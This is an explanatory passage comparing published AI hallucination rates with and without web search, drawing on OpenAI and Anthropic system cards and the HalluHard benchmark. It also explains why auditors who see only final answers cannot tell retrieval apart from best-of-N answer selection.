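To measure what search adds, a provider would have to report the same model's errors on the same questions with search on and off. Published figures usually cover only one condition. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the 2025 GPT-5 system card, covers errors with search on.

| Model | Incorrect claims, % | Answers with a major incorrect claim, % | Correct claims per answer |
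|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 4.5 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7 | 22.0 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 (main) | 9.6 | 11.6 | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9 | 20.6 | 6.8 |

The last column helps show whether a model lowered its error rate by giving vague answers. The thinking version of GPT-5 had about a third of o3's percentage of incorrect claims and made nearly as many correct ones, so it didn't get its lower error rate by saying much less. In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, which covers public benchmarks of long factual answers, the same model's rate was 0.7% to 1.0%. The choice of questions and grading method can evidently change the rate severalfold.

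A newer card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), uses three sets of prompts chosen to be difficult: fact-heavy conversations, conversations in which users had reported errors by earlier models, and medical, legal and financial questions. A grading model with web access looked for factual errors. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. The second set favours a newer model because it was selected for older models' errors, but the improvement on the other two was about as large. OpenAI warns that the rates don't represent everyday use. The results don't separate answers that used search from answers that didn't. The grader could also accept a false claim if it finds the same false page as the model.

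*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that all three of the card's benchmarks for factual errors ran without web search or other tools. Comparing these results with those another company got with search can't show the effect of search, because the models, questions and grading all differ.

Search doesn't remove errors. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a set of 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A second model asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. The best system in the study, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, made things up in about 30% of cases. Opus 4.5 is no longer a current model, and the figure is an average over all four subjects, so it isn't an estimate of how often specialised legal research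 tools make things up.

### Telling search and selection apart from outside

Even a comparison with search on and off would not show the effect of selection. A provider may draw several answers and return one without telling the user. OpenAI does disclose something similar. *GPT-5.5* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model with a setting that uses "parallel test time compute", which could mean best-of-N, voting or a further step that merges several attempts. OpenAI generally treats the safety results for GPT-5.5 as a good guide to the Pro version, and tests Pro separately where it thinks the setting could matter.

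An auditor who sees only final answers can't work out which method produced them. On the invented question, a system that returns A 95% of the time could be one of at least three designs:

- One sample from a model that reads a good passage, which raises A to 0.95.
- The best of four samples from a model that reads a weaker passage, which raises A only to 0.53, with a perfect scorer.
- The best of 149 closed-book samples, with a perfect scorer and no retrieval.

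A false passage could break the first system but not the third, and a faulty scorer could break the second and third but not the first. An audit would give all three systems the same grade if neither fault occurred during it.

The news audits also had no closed-book condition, so they can't show whether an error came from a bad source, a misreading of a good one, or the model's memory. An auditor could learn a little more by asking each question many times and checking whether the sources and the answers vary together. To separate the effects of retrieval and selection, a provider would have to publish error rates for the same model and questions with neither method, with each alone and with both, as Fang and colleagues did for Llama 3.1 8B.
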